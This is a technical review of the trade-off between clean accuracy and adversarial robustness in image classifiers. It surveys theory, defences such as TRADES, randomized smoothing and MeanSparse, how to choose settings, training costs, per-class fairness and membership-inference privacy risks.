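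The proof is sound, but the measurements don't establish its premise. The proof's classifier needs to know every picture that could belong to each class, while Yang and colleagues could measure only the pictures in the collections. A sample can look well separated even when the underlying classes overlap, as in the task of Tsipras and colleagues. In a sample of 50,000 inputs from that task, with 10,000 weak features each, the closest pair with opposite labels would typically differ by more than 4 in some feature, about 70 times the attacker's budget of 0.06. This sample would pass the separation test far more easily than CIFAR-10 does, yet no classifier for the task is both 99% accurate and robust. A classifier could be perfectly accurate and robust on the 50,000 sampled inputs, but only by memorising them. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not guarantee accuracy and robustness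 on the whole distribution, but they expect close pairs to be rare.

Human vision is better evidence. People recognise most photographs and hardly notice changes of 8/255, so a fairly accurate and robust classifier certainly exists. But this doesn't show that a robust classifier can be as accurate as the best undefended networks. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people score below machines on some benchmarks, possibly because the machines use fragile features that people ignore. Bartoldson and colleagues tested volunteers, who scored about 90% on altered pictures. That is much better than today's defended networks do, but well below the best undefended network's accuracy on unaltered pictures.

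### Learning from limited data

Even if a suitable classifier exists, a network has to learn it from a limited number of examples. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) shows how much harder this can be when the classifier must be robust. In its task, the two classes are clouds of points around opposite centres, $\theta$ and $-\theta$, in $d$ dimensions. The coordinates of $\theta$ have a typical size of 1, and each data point is its class's centre plus noise with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of about $d^{1/4}$.

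One labelled example is enough for 99% clean accuracy if the constants are suitable. The example gives a very noisy estimate of $\theta$, but on an unaltered input the errors in different coordinates mostly cancel. An attacker can make them add up. If a classifier averages $n$ examples, the noise left in each coordinate is about $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, and an attacker who shifts all $d$ coordinates by $\varepsilon$ gains about $\varepsilon d\sigma/\sqrt{n}$ from it. The useful signal is about $d$. The signal is larger only if

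$$n>\varepsilon^2\sigma^2\approx\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$$

This is a rough version of the calculation. Schmidt and colleagues prove that no learning algorithm can do much better, because with fewer than about $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}/\log d$ examples, robust accuracy is close to chance.

Prach and Lampert construct a task with an even larger difference. The label can be any function of a list of $\pm1$ features, and one extra feature gives the label directly but is so small that an attacker can erase it. An ordinary classifier uses the small feature and is always right. A perfectly robust classifier also exists, but it needs the correct label for every combination of the other features. For 50,000 training examples, their construction uses 22 such features, which have about 4.2 million combinations. The training set covers at most 1.2% of these and gives no information about the rest, so on average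 no learning method gets above 50.6% robust accuracy.

Both results explain why robust accuracy is low, but not why clean accuracy falls. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) helps explain the fall by showing that extra training examples can do harm even when their labels are correct. Suppose the right answer is a weighted sum of three features with weights $(1,0,2)$, and the only training example has features $(0,0,1)$ and answer 2. If training chooses the smallest weights that fit, it finds $(0,0,2)$. Adding an example with features $(1,1,0)$ and its correct answer, 1, changes the weights to $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,2)$. The first weight is now closer to correct, but the second, which was correct, is now wrong. If the second feature has a variance of 10 in ordinary use and the first a variance of 1, the mean squared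 error rises from 1 to 2.75. With enough varied examples, training would find the correct weights and the harm would disappear.

Adversarial training also adds correct examples, because it keeps the original labels on altered pictures. Raghunathan and colleagues found that adversarial training loses less clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 as the labelled training set grows. They then tested robust self-training, in which an ordinary network labels extra pictures and a second network is adversarially trained on both the original and extra pictures. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019), an earlier paper from the same group, had found that this method mostly removes the trade-off in a simple curve-fitting problem. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that it completely removes the loss of clean accuracy in linear problems without noise, given unlimited unlabelled data.

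On CIFAR-10 the improvement was large but incomplete. The table shows their results with the same network design throughout, at a budget of 8/255.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (20 steps of PGD) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Ordinary, with 500,000 extra pictures | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Adversarial, with the same extra pictures | 91.8% | 58.5% |

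The extra pictures helped the ordinary network too, so the fair comparison is between networks trained on the same data. The accuracy gap between those networks shrank from 7.9 points to 4.6. The loss also depended on what the attacker could do. When the attacker could only rotate and shift the pictures, a network trained on the worst of ten such changes had 95.0% clean accuracy, slightly above an undefended network's 94.6%.

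Tsipras and colleagues report a result that seems to conflict with this. With few training images, adversarial training could improve clean accuracy, most clearly on handwritten digits, but it began to reduce it as the training set grew. Both findings can hold if the loss first grows with more data and later shrinks. Raghunathan and colleagues cite 2020 theoretical work by Min and colleagues in which this happens for small perturbations, and the loss disappears in the limit of infinite data.

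### The target used in training

Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, attribute part of the lost accuracy to the goal of adversarial training. Suppose a blurry picture has a 90% chance of showing a cat, and a slightly different picture nearby has a 60% chance. Standard adversarial training pushes the network to give 90% for both when it attacks the first picture, and 60% for both when it attacks the second. The correct probabilities therefore do not minimise the training loss, and a network that does minimise it smooths out real differences. In a one-dimensional test, a small network trained this way did not converge to the correct probabilities, though 60,000 examples gave it ample data.

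Pang and colleagues propose comparing the network's answer at each altered input with the correct probabilities at that input. A network that gives the correct probabilities then has zero loss, so accuracy and robustness no longer conflict. Nobody knows those probabilities for real photographs, but Pang and colleagues prove that the ordinary adversarial loss stays within a fixed distance of the new one if the difference between probabilities is measured suitably. In practice, they replace the usual logarithmic measure (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) with squared error.

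Pang and colleagues' method raised the clean accuracy of a WideResNet-28-10 trained with a million synthetic images from 85.97% to 88.61% on CIFAR-10, while robust accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 60.73% to 61.04%. Some of the gain in clean accuracy may come from the lower weight on robustness that they also recommend. The undefended WideResNet-28-10 on RobustBench has 94.78% clean accuracy, so most of the gap between defended and undefended networks remained. Pang and colleagues accept that limited data can still cause a trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

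Pang and colleagues' argument concerns the probabilities used in training, so it does not answer Tsipras and colleagues, whose 19% bound concerns only whether the final label is right. For testing, Pang and colleagues keep the usual definition of robust accuracy and assume that no allowed change alters the correct label, which is the point in dispute.

### How much current methods waste

If training methods lose accuracy unnecessarily, changing them should raise clean accuracy without adding data or making the network less robust. Yang and colleagues found signs of this in 2020. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 99.84% of unaltered training pictures correctly but only 83.51% of test pictures, a gap of more than 16 points, compared with about 6 for an undefended network. They added dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. On SVHN, it raised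 the clean accuracy of a network trained with TRADES from 91.85% to 94.10% and its robust accuracy under a short PGD attack from 54.37% to 62.41%. The undefended network had 96.66% clean accuracy, so dropout recovered almost half of the loss. Dropout helped less on CIFAR-10.

More recent work looks at which training examples cause the loss. In *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, Wang and Liu (2025) trained ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 and measured how much its class scores changed when an attacker altered a picture. When they attacked an adversarially trained network with PGD, the scores changed less on the pictures it then got wrong than on those it still got right. This is evidence against the common assumption that adversarial training fails on hard examples because the network has not learned them well enough. An ordinarily trained network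 under random noise showed the expected pattern, with scores changing more on the pictures it got wrong.

Wang and Liu conclude that the network has learned these examples too thoroughly, and that by holding its scores almost constant around them, it loses the information it needs to place the decision boundary well. They propose making the scores change in proportion to the alteration, and report better clean and robust accuracy than with four standard methods. But the measurement has a simpler explanation. A picture close to the decision boundary needs only a small change in scores to be misclassified, and the failures include pictures that the network misclassified before the attack, which need no change at all. The experiment shows that steadier scores are not enough to prevent failures, but it doesn't show that the steadiness causes them.

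Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, ran a more direct test by changing the training. They identified boundary samples, training pictures that the network classifies correctly but that an attack can make it misclassify with a tenth of the usual budget (0.8/255). They then trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, altering these pictures less or not at all, and the rest at full strength. Robust accuracy hardly changed, and clean accuracy rose when the boundary samples were altered by a suitable amount. When they instead weakened the alterations of the other pictures, robust accuracy fell sharply.

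This is good evidence that standard adversarial training loses some clean accuracy without gaining robustness in return, at least in one small network. It does not contradict the bound of Tsipras and colleagues, which limits how high clean and robust accuracy can be together. A network below that limit can still improve both.

An experiment by Bai, Wang and colleagues in *A Geometric Probe of the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-off* (February 2026) weakly supports the opposite side. They enlarged CIFAR-10 pictures by inserting rows and columns of constant pixels between the original ones. The clean accuracy of an undefended ResNet-18 rose from 90.47% to 95.63%, and its robust accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 0.01% to 0.00%. They attribute both changes to steep slopes in the loss along the inserted pixels. Because these pixels never vary in training, training doesn't limit how strongly the network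 reacts when an attacker changes them. When they reset the inserted pixels to their constant value after the attack, accuracy recovered to 86.25%.

The original network had almost no robustness to lose, so the experiment cannot show that the extra accuracy reduced it. The 86.25% figure is also not a robust accuracy in the usual sense, because the attack could rely on changes to inserted pixels, which the reset then erased. Bai and colleagues did not try an adaptive attack limited to the original pixels. They describe the reset as a diagnostic tool, not a defence.

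Their other results also weaken the explanation. When they enlarged the pictures by a factor of 2 instead of 5, clean accuracy was still 95.13%, but accuracy after the reset was 0.00%. The network had gained nearly as much accuracy even though its weakness was in the original pixels. Part of the gain may come from the larger pictures themselves, since the network's first layer skips every other position and so discards detail from small ones.

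### The observation that would decide

The most useful experiment would train the same network with and without the defense on increasingly large datasets, at a fixed perturbation budget. If the accuracy gap disappeared while the defended network stayed highly robust, the loss would not be inherent for those images and that budget. In the experiments of Raghunathan and colleagues, the gap fell from 7.9 to 4.6 points, but they covered only a small range of dataset sizes.

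A gap that stopped shrinking would be harder to interpret, because a poor training method could also cause it. To show that the loss is inherent, researchers would need to find the overlap between classes that the proofs assume, with enough altered pictures that could just as well be unaltered pictures of another class to account for the gap. The closest evidence comes from the human test by Bartoldson and colleagues, in which some altered pictures no longer fitted their labels. Such pictures limit robust accuracy, but they need not reduce clean accuracy unless they resemble pictures that occur naturally in another class. Nobody has shown this overlap for photographs at the usual budgets, whereas several groups have used more data or better training to recover clean accuracy without losing robustness. At least part of today's loss is therefore avoidable, though defenders still have to accept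 it in the networks now available.

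## Choosing a defence and setting its strength

Nearly all of the defences available now give up some clean accuracy, and most have a setting that controls how much.

### The Pareto front

A defender can compare the available defences by plotting clean accuracy against robust accuracy. A defence lies on the Pareto front if every defence that beats it on one measure is worse on the other. The defender can discard every defence off the front without knowing anything about the application, because some alternative is better on one measure and at least as good on the other.

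In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) recommend comparing defences on such a plot. They point out that there is usually no mathematically best trade-off. If a new method has higher clean accuracy than an old one but lower robust accuracy, it is not an improvement in general, and each organisation has to decide which property matters more for its system.

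*Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off* (Waseda, Chang and Echizen, 2024) lists 16 results for one architecture, WideResNet-34-10, on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Plotting them narrows the choice to the four on the front.

| Method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) |
|---|---|---|
| AR-AT | 90.81% | 50.77% |
| AR-AT with weight averaging | 90.06% | 54.03% |
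| AT+HF | 87.53% | 55.58% |
| TRADES+AWP+Rand | 86.10% | 57.10% |

AR-AT is Waseda and colleagues' own method. Standard adversarial training is worse than all four on both measures, at 86.06% and 46.26%. Ten of the 16 results come from other groups' papers, so differences of a few tenths of a point may reflect how each group trained its network.

Waseda and colleagues rank the methods by the sum of clean and robust accuracy, which puts AR-AT with weight averaging first at 144.09 and TRADES+AWP+Rand second at 143.20. The sum gives the two accuracies equal weight, which is right if half of all inputs are attacks and all errors are equally serious. Few systems come close to meeting those conditions. By the earlier break-even reasoning, TRADES+AWP+Rand makes fewer errors than AR-AT with weight averaging only if more than about 56% of inputs are attacks.

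### TRADES and its weight

TRADES, the training method of Zhang and colleagues, has an explicit setting for moving along the front. It minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[L\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)+\beta\max_{x'}L\big(f_\theta(x),f_\theta(x')\big)\Big]$$

where $f_\theta(x)$ is the network's output for an unaltered picture $x$, $y$ is the correct label, and $x'$ is any picture within the budget. The first term is the ordinary training loss. The second measures how much an attacker can change the network's output, whether or not that output was correct, and the weight $\beta$ sets its importance. (Zhang and colleagues write the weight as $1/\lambda$.) The second term doesn't involve the label, so a defender can also compute it on unlabelled pictures.

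The attack inside TRADES searches for the image whose output differs most from the output for $x$. At $x$ itself, the difference and its gradient are both zero, so the attack would have no direction to follow. The algorithm therefore adds tiny random noise before the first step.

Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 at ten weights, with a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255), and attacked them with 20 steps of PGD. The last column below gives the robust accuracy gained for each point of clean accuracy lost, compared with the row above.

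| Weight $\beta$ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Robust points gained per clean point lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% | |
| 0.2 | 89.56% | 37.71% | 6.4 |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% | 2.7 |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% | 2.0 |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% | 1.0 |
| 4 | 82.90% | 50.25% | 0.6 |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% | 0.3 |

Robustness rises a lot with the first increases in weight and very little with the last ones. A larger network, WideResNet-34-10, had 88.64% clean and 49.14% robust accuracy at a weight of 1, and 84.92% and 56.61% at a weight of 6. At a weight of 1, it had higher clean and robust accuracy than the ResNet-18, so a larger network can improve both, while changing the weight only trades one for the other. Today's best networks far outperform these 2019 results, which remain useful because few papers report so many settings.

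A defender can't simply copy a weight from a paper. Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, also trained ResNet-18 with TRADES on CIFAR-10. Their network with a weight of 0.2 had 91.49% clean accuracy but only 3.31% robust accuracy at 8/255, compared with 37.71% for Zhang and colleagues' network. If both groups define the weight in the same way, as the direction of the results suggests, the difference must come from other details of training.

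### The training budget

Changing the training budget is a second way to set the strength of a defence, and it works for almost any form of adversarial training. Hou and Liu trained a separate ResNet-18 at each of five budgets and tested every network at all five with 20-step PGD. The table gives their CIFAR-10 accuracies in percent, with clean accuracy at a test budget of 0.

| Training | Test at 0 | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
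|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget 0 (undefended) | 95.09 | 57.86 | 8.94 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| Budget 1/255 | 93.09 | 86.80 | 76.80 | 51.01 | 20.50 |
| Budget 2/255 | 91.11 | 85.81 | 79.28 | 61.39 | 28.68 |
| Budget 4/255 | 88.51 | 83.92 | 78.61 | 65.51 | 36.57 |
| Budget 8/255 | 84.07 | 80.27 | 75.82 | 65.71 | 43.10 |
| Random budget for each example | 87.59 | 83.78 | 78.58 | 67.01 | 39.21 |
| TCN, fixed at 8/255 | 87.44 | 83.73 | 79.58 | 69.80 | 45.16 |
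| TCN, matched to each test | 93.85 | 87.46 | 80.49 | 66.36 | 45.16 |

Training at 1/255 lowers clean accuracy by two points and raises robust accuracy at 2/255 from 8.94% to 76.80%. If attackers can only make very small changes, training at 1/255 is better than training at 8/255, because the network trained at 8/255 is less accurate at 0, 1/255 and 2/255. The loss of clean accuracy can be smaller with other kinds of data. Hou and Liu repeated the experiment on a classifier of news articles, using an attack that swaps words for similar ones. Training at the largest of six strengths reduced clean accuracy only from 94.2% to 93.1%, and raised accuracy under the strongest attack from 7.9% to 23.3%.

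The last two rows describe Hou and Liu's own design, the Threat Conditional Network (TCN). It takes the expected budget as an extra input, which a small added module uses to rescale and shift the network's intermediate results. Training draws a different budget for each example. The module increases the number of weights by 4.6% and the amount of arithmetic by less than 0.1%.

No single setting gives the network both the 93.85% clean accuracy and the 45.16% robust accuracy at 8/255 in the matched row, because Hou and Liu set the network to the true strength of the attack for each column. Set to 0, it has 93.85% clean accuracy but only 11.68% robust accuracy at 8/255. In use, a defender would first have to work out whether someone had altered the input. Vassilev and colleagues cite a proof by Tramèr that detecting adversarial examples is equivalent to classifying them robustly, so a reliable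 detector is no easier to build than a robust classifier. Hou and Liu leave unknown attack strengths to future work.

The fixed row is therefore the one to compare with other defences. It still beats ordinary adversarial training at 8/255 by 3.37 points of clean accuracy and 2.06 points of robust accuracy. The advantage does not carry over to Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small pictures in 200 classes, where a WideResNet-28-10 version of TCN had 21.82% robust accuracy at 8/255, against 39.61% for the network trained only at that budget. Hou and Liu's summary that TCN matches or surpasses specialised networks therefore overstates the results.

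### Extra data and additions to a finished network

More training data is the most reliable way to improve clean and robust accuracy together. Where real pictures are scarce, developers train a generative model on the existing ones and use it to produce new labelled examples. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training*, attribute most of the impressive recent progress to extra or generated data, and write that other methods still typically lose more than ten points of clean accuracy. Pang and colleagues' results support this. Their WideResNet-28-10, trained with a million synthetic pictures, has higher clean and robust accuracy than TRADES+AWP+Rand, the most robust of the 16 results above, although it is a smaller network. The drawback is the computation needed to generate the pictures and train on them.

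MixedNUTS avoids retraining by combining an ordinary classifier with a robust one. It takes a weighted average of their predicted probabilities, with a weight $\alpha$ of at least one half on the robust network. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.8, and an attack makes the ordinary network give 99% to dog for an image of a cat. If the robust network still gives 70% to cat and 20% to dog, the mixture correctly gives about 56% to cat and 36% to dog. On an unaltered image of a cat, the robust network may wrongly give 45% to dog and 40% to cat, but the mixture is still correct if the ordinary network gives 99% to cat.

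The ordinary network can shift the comparison between two classes by at most $1-\alpha$, however badly an attacker fools it. The mixture therefore stays correct if the robust network's lead for the right class is larger than $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$, or 25 percentage points in this example. MixedNUTS also transforms the robust network's outputs to increase its confidence in clear cases relative to doubtful ones. This helps because robust networks tend to be more confident when they are right than when they are wrong, even under attack. On CIFAR-100, MixedNUTS has much higher clean accuracy than the leader but is slightly less robust. Every prediction requires running both networks, and a fair test has to attack them together.

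MeanSparse takes less computation to run. For each channel of a trained network's intermediate results, it records the mean and the spread over the training data. In use, it replaces any value within a chosen band around the mean with the mean, so small changes within the band have no effect. A wider band blocks more of the attacker's changes but also erases more real information. The replacement also removes the gradients that standard attacks follow. This is why the apparent gain on CIFAR-100 disappeared under an adapted attack, which leaves little reason to choose MeanSparse for that network.

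### Randomized smoothing

Adversarial training gives no guarantee against attacks that nobody has tried. Vassilev and colleagues name two approaches that do give guarantees: formal verification, which proves properties of a network mathematically but scales poorly, and randomized smoothing, which works even on ImageNet. They credit smoothing to Lecuyer and colleagues, with improvements by Cohen and colleagues.

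A smoothed classifier makes many copies of the input, adds fresh random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each, classifies every copy, and returns the most common answer. Let $p$ be the probability that a noisy copy gets this answer. If an attacker moves the input by an $\ell_2$ distance $r$, the cloud of noisy copies moves with it, but the new cloud overlaps the old one. In the worst case, the probability of the original answer falls to

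$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-r/\sigma\big)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This stays above one half, and the answer cannot change, as long as

$$r<\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

With $\sigma=0.5$ and $p=0.99$, for example, no change smaller than 1.16 can alter the answer. The guarantee covers every attack within that distance, including ones not yet invented, but the answer may still be wrong.

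The classifier has to estimate $p$ by sampling, so a certificate takes many passes through the network, where an ordinary prediction takes one. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same answer, the defender can be 99.9% confident that $p$ is at least 0.9931, which certifies a radius of about $2.5\sigma$, the largest possible with that many copies. Using 100,000 copies takes a hundred times as much computation but raises this maximum only to about $3.8\sigma$.

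Raising $\sigma$ extends the certificate too, but stronger noise hides more of the picture and lowers clean accuracy. The usual remedy is to train the classifier on noisy pictures. Vassilev and colleagues describe a newer one, in which a pretrained generative model removes the noise before an ordinary classifier labels the picture. Smoothing suits some threat models better than others. To cover every change of up to 8/255 per pixel value on CIFAR-10, the $\ell_2$ radius has to be about 1.74. With $\sigma=0.5$, that requires at least 99.975% of noisy copies to receive the same label.

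### Newer training methods

Methods such as TRADES penalise differences between a network's responses to a picture and to an altered version of it. Waseda and colleagues found that a version of this penalty, applied to the network's internal representations, often pushes weights in the opposite direction to the classification loss. This happened for over 40% of the weights in one ResNet-18. The penalty pulls the two pictures' representations towards each other, and moving the original picture's representation towards that of the altered picture can destroy information the network needs for classification.

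The second problem involves batch normalisation layers, which rescale intermediate results using their average and spread over a batch of training pictures. Clean and altered pictures have different statistics, so a single average fits neither well.

AR-AT pulls only the altered picture's representation towards the clean one, and gives clean and altered pictures separate batch normalisation layers during training. The first change alone made a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 slightly worse, but the two together raised its clean accuracy from 82.93% to 85.51% and its robust accuracy from 46.50% to 49.30%. The full method, which adds several refinements, reached 87.82% and 49.02%, against 81.25% and 48.54% for TRADES, so most of its advantage over TRADES is in clean accuracy. The method may not transfer directly to transformers, which do not use batch normalisation.

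The choice of training method may matter less than these tables suggest. Wang, Liu and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 networks trained with four different methods. For more than 80% of test pictures, either all four networks resisted or all four failed. They conclude that it is unreasonable to require a network to put every altered picture in the same class as the original, so they add a "dummy" class for each real one. Training steers altered pictures mainly towards the dummy classes, and a lookup then converts each dummy class back to the real one. They report higher accuracy on both original and altered pictures. However, a tester has to treat each class and its dummy as one, because a standard attack may stop once it has moved a cat into the dummy class for cats, which the lookup would convert back to the correct class.

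### The training bill

Each step of PGD needs a forward pass through the network to compute the loss and a backward pass to compute its gradient. The steps can't run in parallel because each one changes the picture that the next one starts from. Ordinary training needs one forward and one backward pass for each batch. A ten-step attack adds ten of each, so training takes about eleven times as much computation. Zhang and colleagues likewise observe that adversarial training is typically more than ten times slower.

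Searching for a good setting multiplies the computation again, since training a network at ten TRADES weights takes about as much as 110 ordinary training runs. This is practical for small networks. Waseda and colleagues trained AR-AT on CIFAR-10 in about two hours for a ResNet-18 and ten for a WideResNet-34-10, using Nvidia A100 graphics processors. The search is impractical for the largest networks, so a defender may have to choose the setting on a smaller network and check it on the large one. An adversarially trained network takes no more computation to run than an undefended one of the same design.

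Single-step training reduces the eleven pairs of passes to two, but it can fail suddenly. In this failure, called catastrophic overfitting, accuracy against multi-step attacks falls to almost zero within a few epochs (runs through the training data), while accuracy against the single-step attack rises, sometimes above clean accuracy. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure partly to attacks of a fixed size, which let the network learn to resist only at the exact points the attack reaches. Its method varies the step size at random and adjusts the upper limit on that size as training proceeds.

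They also propose a warning signal that needs almost no extra computation. Single-step training already computes one gradient to build the attack and another to update the weights, so the algorithm only has to compare their directions. In one CIFAR-10 run, the directions began to diverge around batch 3,775, about 50 batches before the robust accuracies visibly separated, which leaves time to stop training or change the attack.

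Memory can limit a defender more than time does, especially when they start from a large pretrained network. Wang, Ding and Wang (2026) found in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* that 5% of the weights in ViT-B, an image transformer, received 67.7% of the total gradient during adversarial training. Their method, SAFT, identifies these weights in one preliminary epoch and then updates only them.

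| Network (CIFAR-10) | All weights: clean | All weights: AutoAttack | SAFT: clean | SAFT: AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 85.04% | 41.16% | 82.55% | 41.61% |
| ViT-S | 83.09% | 40.53% | 78.13% | 38.47% |
| Swin-B | 72.00% | 35.92% | 67.37% | 33.20% |

SAFT is worse than full adversarial training on both measures for two of the three networks. It beats LoRA, the usual way to adapt a large network by training a small set of added weights, on both measures for all three. On ViT-B, SAFT reduced peak memory from 6.55 to 5.58 GiB but saved no time, because it still calculates every gradient. It makes sense for a defender who can't fit full adversarial training into memory.

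Models that process images and text together are even harder to defend. Vassilev and colleagues warn that adversarial training may become prohibitively expensive as the number of combinations of input types grows. Defending each input type separately is unlikely to be enough, because researchers have found efficient attacks that alter several types at once.

In their scaling study, Bartoldson and colleagues found that earlier record holders had used more computation than their robustness required. By better balancing network size and amount of data, they beat the previous CIFAR-10 record with 20% less computation in training and 70% less for each prediction. But the ceiling they predict still applies, so a defender shouldn't expect more computation to remove the trade-off.

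### Picking the operating point

The defender first specifies the threat model and sets aside validation pictures, separate from the training set and the final test set. The defender then trains an undefended network and defended ones at perhaps four or five strengths, all on the same data. It helps to save each network regularly during training and keep the version with the best validation results, because robust accuracy on new pictures can fall if training continues too long. Finally, the defender measures clean and robust accuracy on the validation pictures, using AutoAttack and, for anything beyond plain adversarial training, an adaptive attack.

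After discarding the networks that are off the Pareto front, the defender can compare the rest with the quantities from the break-even calculation: the share $q$ of inputs that are attacks, and the cost $k$ of an error under attack relative to an ordinary one. A stronger setting is worthwhile if

$$\frac{\text{robust accuracy gained}}{\text{clean accuracy lost}}>\frac{1-q}{kq}$$

If 1% of inputs are attacks and an error under attack does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary one, the right side is 0.99. The best weight in Zhang and colleagues' table is then 3, because the step from 2 to 3 gains 1.04 points of robust accuracy per point of clean accuracy lost, and the next step gains only 0.6. If an error under attack does only 20 times as much harm, the right side is 4.95 and the best weight is 0.2. If $q$ and $k$ are rough guesses, the defender should check whether the choice changes across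 a range of values. Some organisations will prefer to set a minimum clean accuracy and take the most robust network that meets it.

Small differences in validation scores shouldn't decide the choice. With 1,000 validation images, a robust accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so the defender could not reliably distinguish between weights of 3, 4 and 5 in that table. The defender also needs to measure the chosen network one final time, on the untouched test set, because the best of several validation scores is partly due to luck.

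Some settings are bad for any values of $q$ and $k$. Hou and Liu's TRADES network with a weight of 0.2 lost 3.6 points of clean accuracy and reached 3.31% robust accuracy, while their network trained at 1/255 had higher clean and robust accuracy. At the other extreme, a defence is probably too strong if the last increase in strength lowered clean accuracy by several points for each point of robust accuracy gained.

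Testing at several budgets reveals other faults. Robust accuracy should fall steadily as the budget grows, since a larger budget includes every change that a smaller one allows. In a network with catastrophic overfitting, Teymourian and colleagues found that accuracy under the single-step attack dropped sharply at 2/255 but was high at 6/255. Clean accuracy does not fall in this case, so measuring it does not reveal the fault.

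The defender should also run these tests on the exact network they will deploy. Waseda and colleagues replaced the usual normalisation layers in one AR-AT network with those meant for clean images, and kept all the other weights the same. Clean accuracy rose from 87.93% to 92.84%, but robust accuracy fell from 52.13% to 1.98%.

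## Testing what else the defence changes

Clean and robust accuracy are averages over a whole test set, so a defended network can score well on both while failing at something its users need. For example, most of the lost accuracy may fall on a single class, or the network may stop working in fog. To find such damage, a defender has to test each function separately and compare the defended network with an undefended one trained on the same data.

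### Classes and groups

In *To be Robust or to be Fair*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained a small ResNet on CIFAR-10 with and without adversarial training at 8/255, and counted the errors in each class. The table gives the two classes on which the undefended network made the most errors and the two on which it made the fewest.

| Class | Clean error, undefended | Clean error, defended | Error under attack, defended |
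|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 11.3% | 34.8% | 82.7% |
| Dog | 10.0% | 26.9% | 66.4% |
| Ship | 3.5% | 6.4% | 40.8% |
| Car | 1.8% | 6.1% | 34.3% |

The average clean error rose from about 7% to 15.5%, but the rise was 23.5 points for cats and 2.9 for ships. Cats also gained the least robustness. Each class has 1,000 test pictures, so chance accounts for only a point or two of these differences. Every class also has the same number of training examples, so a shortage of cat pictures is not the cause. Xu and colleagues found the same pattern in a larger network, on house numbers, and with randomized smoothing.

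They explain it with a task in which one class is more spread out than the other. Suppose a single feature has mean −2 and standard deviation 1 in the compact class, and mean 2 and standard deviation 2 in the spread-out class. The threshold with the lowest average error on unaltered inputs is about −0.34, and it misclassifies 4.9% of the compact class and 12.1% of the spread-out class. An attacker who can shift the feature by 1 effectively moves the two means to −1 and 1. The best threshold against this attacker is about 0.24. On unaltered inputs, it misclassifies 1.3% of the compact class and 18.9% of the spread-out class. The average error rises by 1.6 points, from 8.5% to 10.1%, but the error on the spread-out class rises by nearly 7 points while the error on the compact class falls.

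Xu and colleagues tried to repair the imbalance by checking each class's error on validation pictures during training. If it was more than 5 points above the average, they gave that class's errors more weight, trained it with a larger perturbation budget, or did both. Adding weight alone cut the worst class's clean error from 33.8% to 22.5% and raised the average only from 15.5% to 16.0%. Their figures for the worst class before repair vary by a point or two. Using both measures cut the worst class's error under attack from 82.7% to 69.5%. The worst class's error was still more than 5 points above the average on the test set. *Hard Adversarial Example Mining for Improving Robust Fairness* (2023) reviewed several later repair methods and judged the results still unsatisfactory.

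If the inputs describe people, the defender should also measure errors for each demographic group. A face recogniser could have similar accuracy for every class and still protect one ethnic group less well than another.

### Leaks about the training data

In a membership inference attack, someone who already has a record tries to find out whether it was in a network's training set. If the network was trained on one hospital's files, a correct guess of "member" reveals that the person was a patient there. Networks tend to be more confident about examples they were trained on, so the simplest version of the attack guesses "member" whenever the confidence is above a threshold.

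Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019), in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, tested six defences with membership inference attacks, which guess whether a record was in the training data. Half the records in each test were, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. On CIFAR-10, the best attack was right 57.4% of the time against the undefended network, 75.7% against the one with standard adversarial training and 67.1% against the one trained with TRADES. All six defences made training records easier to identify, including three that come with proofs of robustness.

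The likely reason is that adversarial training makes the network's answers much more stable around its training pictures than around new ones. Under attack, the CIFAR-10 network was right on 96.1% of training pictures but only 46.6% of test pictures. An attacker can exploit this difference by altering a picture slightly and checking whether the network stays confident.

*Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a review, still describes adversarially trained models as particularly exposed to membership inference, but methods for measuring that exposure have changed. Testing an attack on a set that is half members makes it look more reliable than it would be where members are rare. Suppose an attack flags 75% of members and 25% of non-members, and only 100 of 10,000 candidates are members. It then flags 75 members and 2,475 non-members, so a flagged candidate is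 a member about 3% of the time. *DeMem* (2024) therefore measures the share of members an attack identifies while wrongly flagging very few non-members.

Low average leakage can also hide a few people whose data is badly exposed. For this reason, Song and Mittal (2020), in *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models*, proposed a separate risk score for each record. Khalil, Blanco-Justicia and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting*, point out that models can leak information about a small part of their training data even when they do not overfit.

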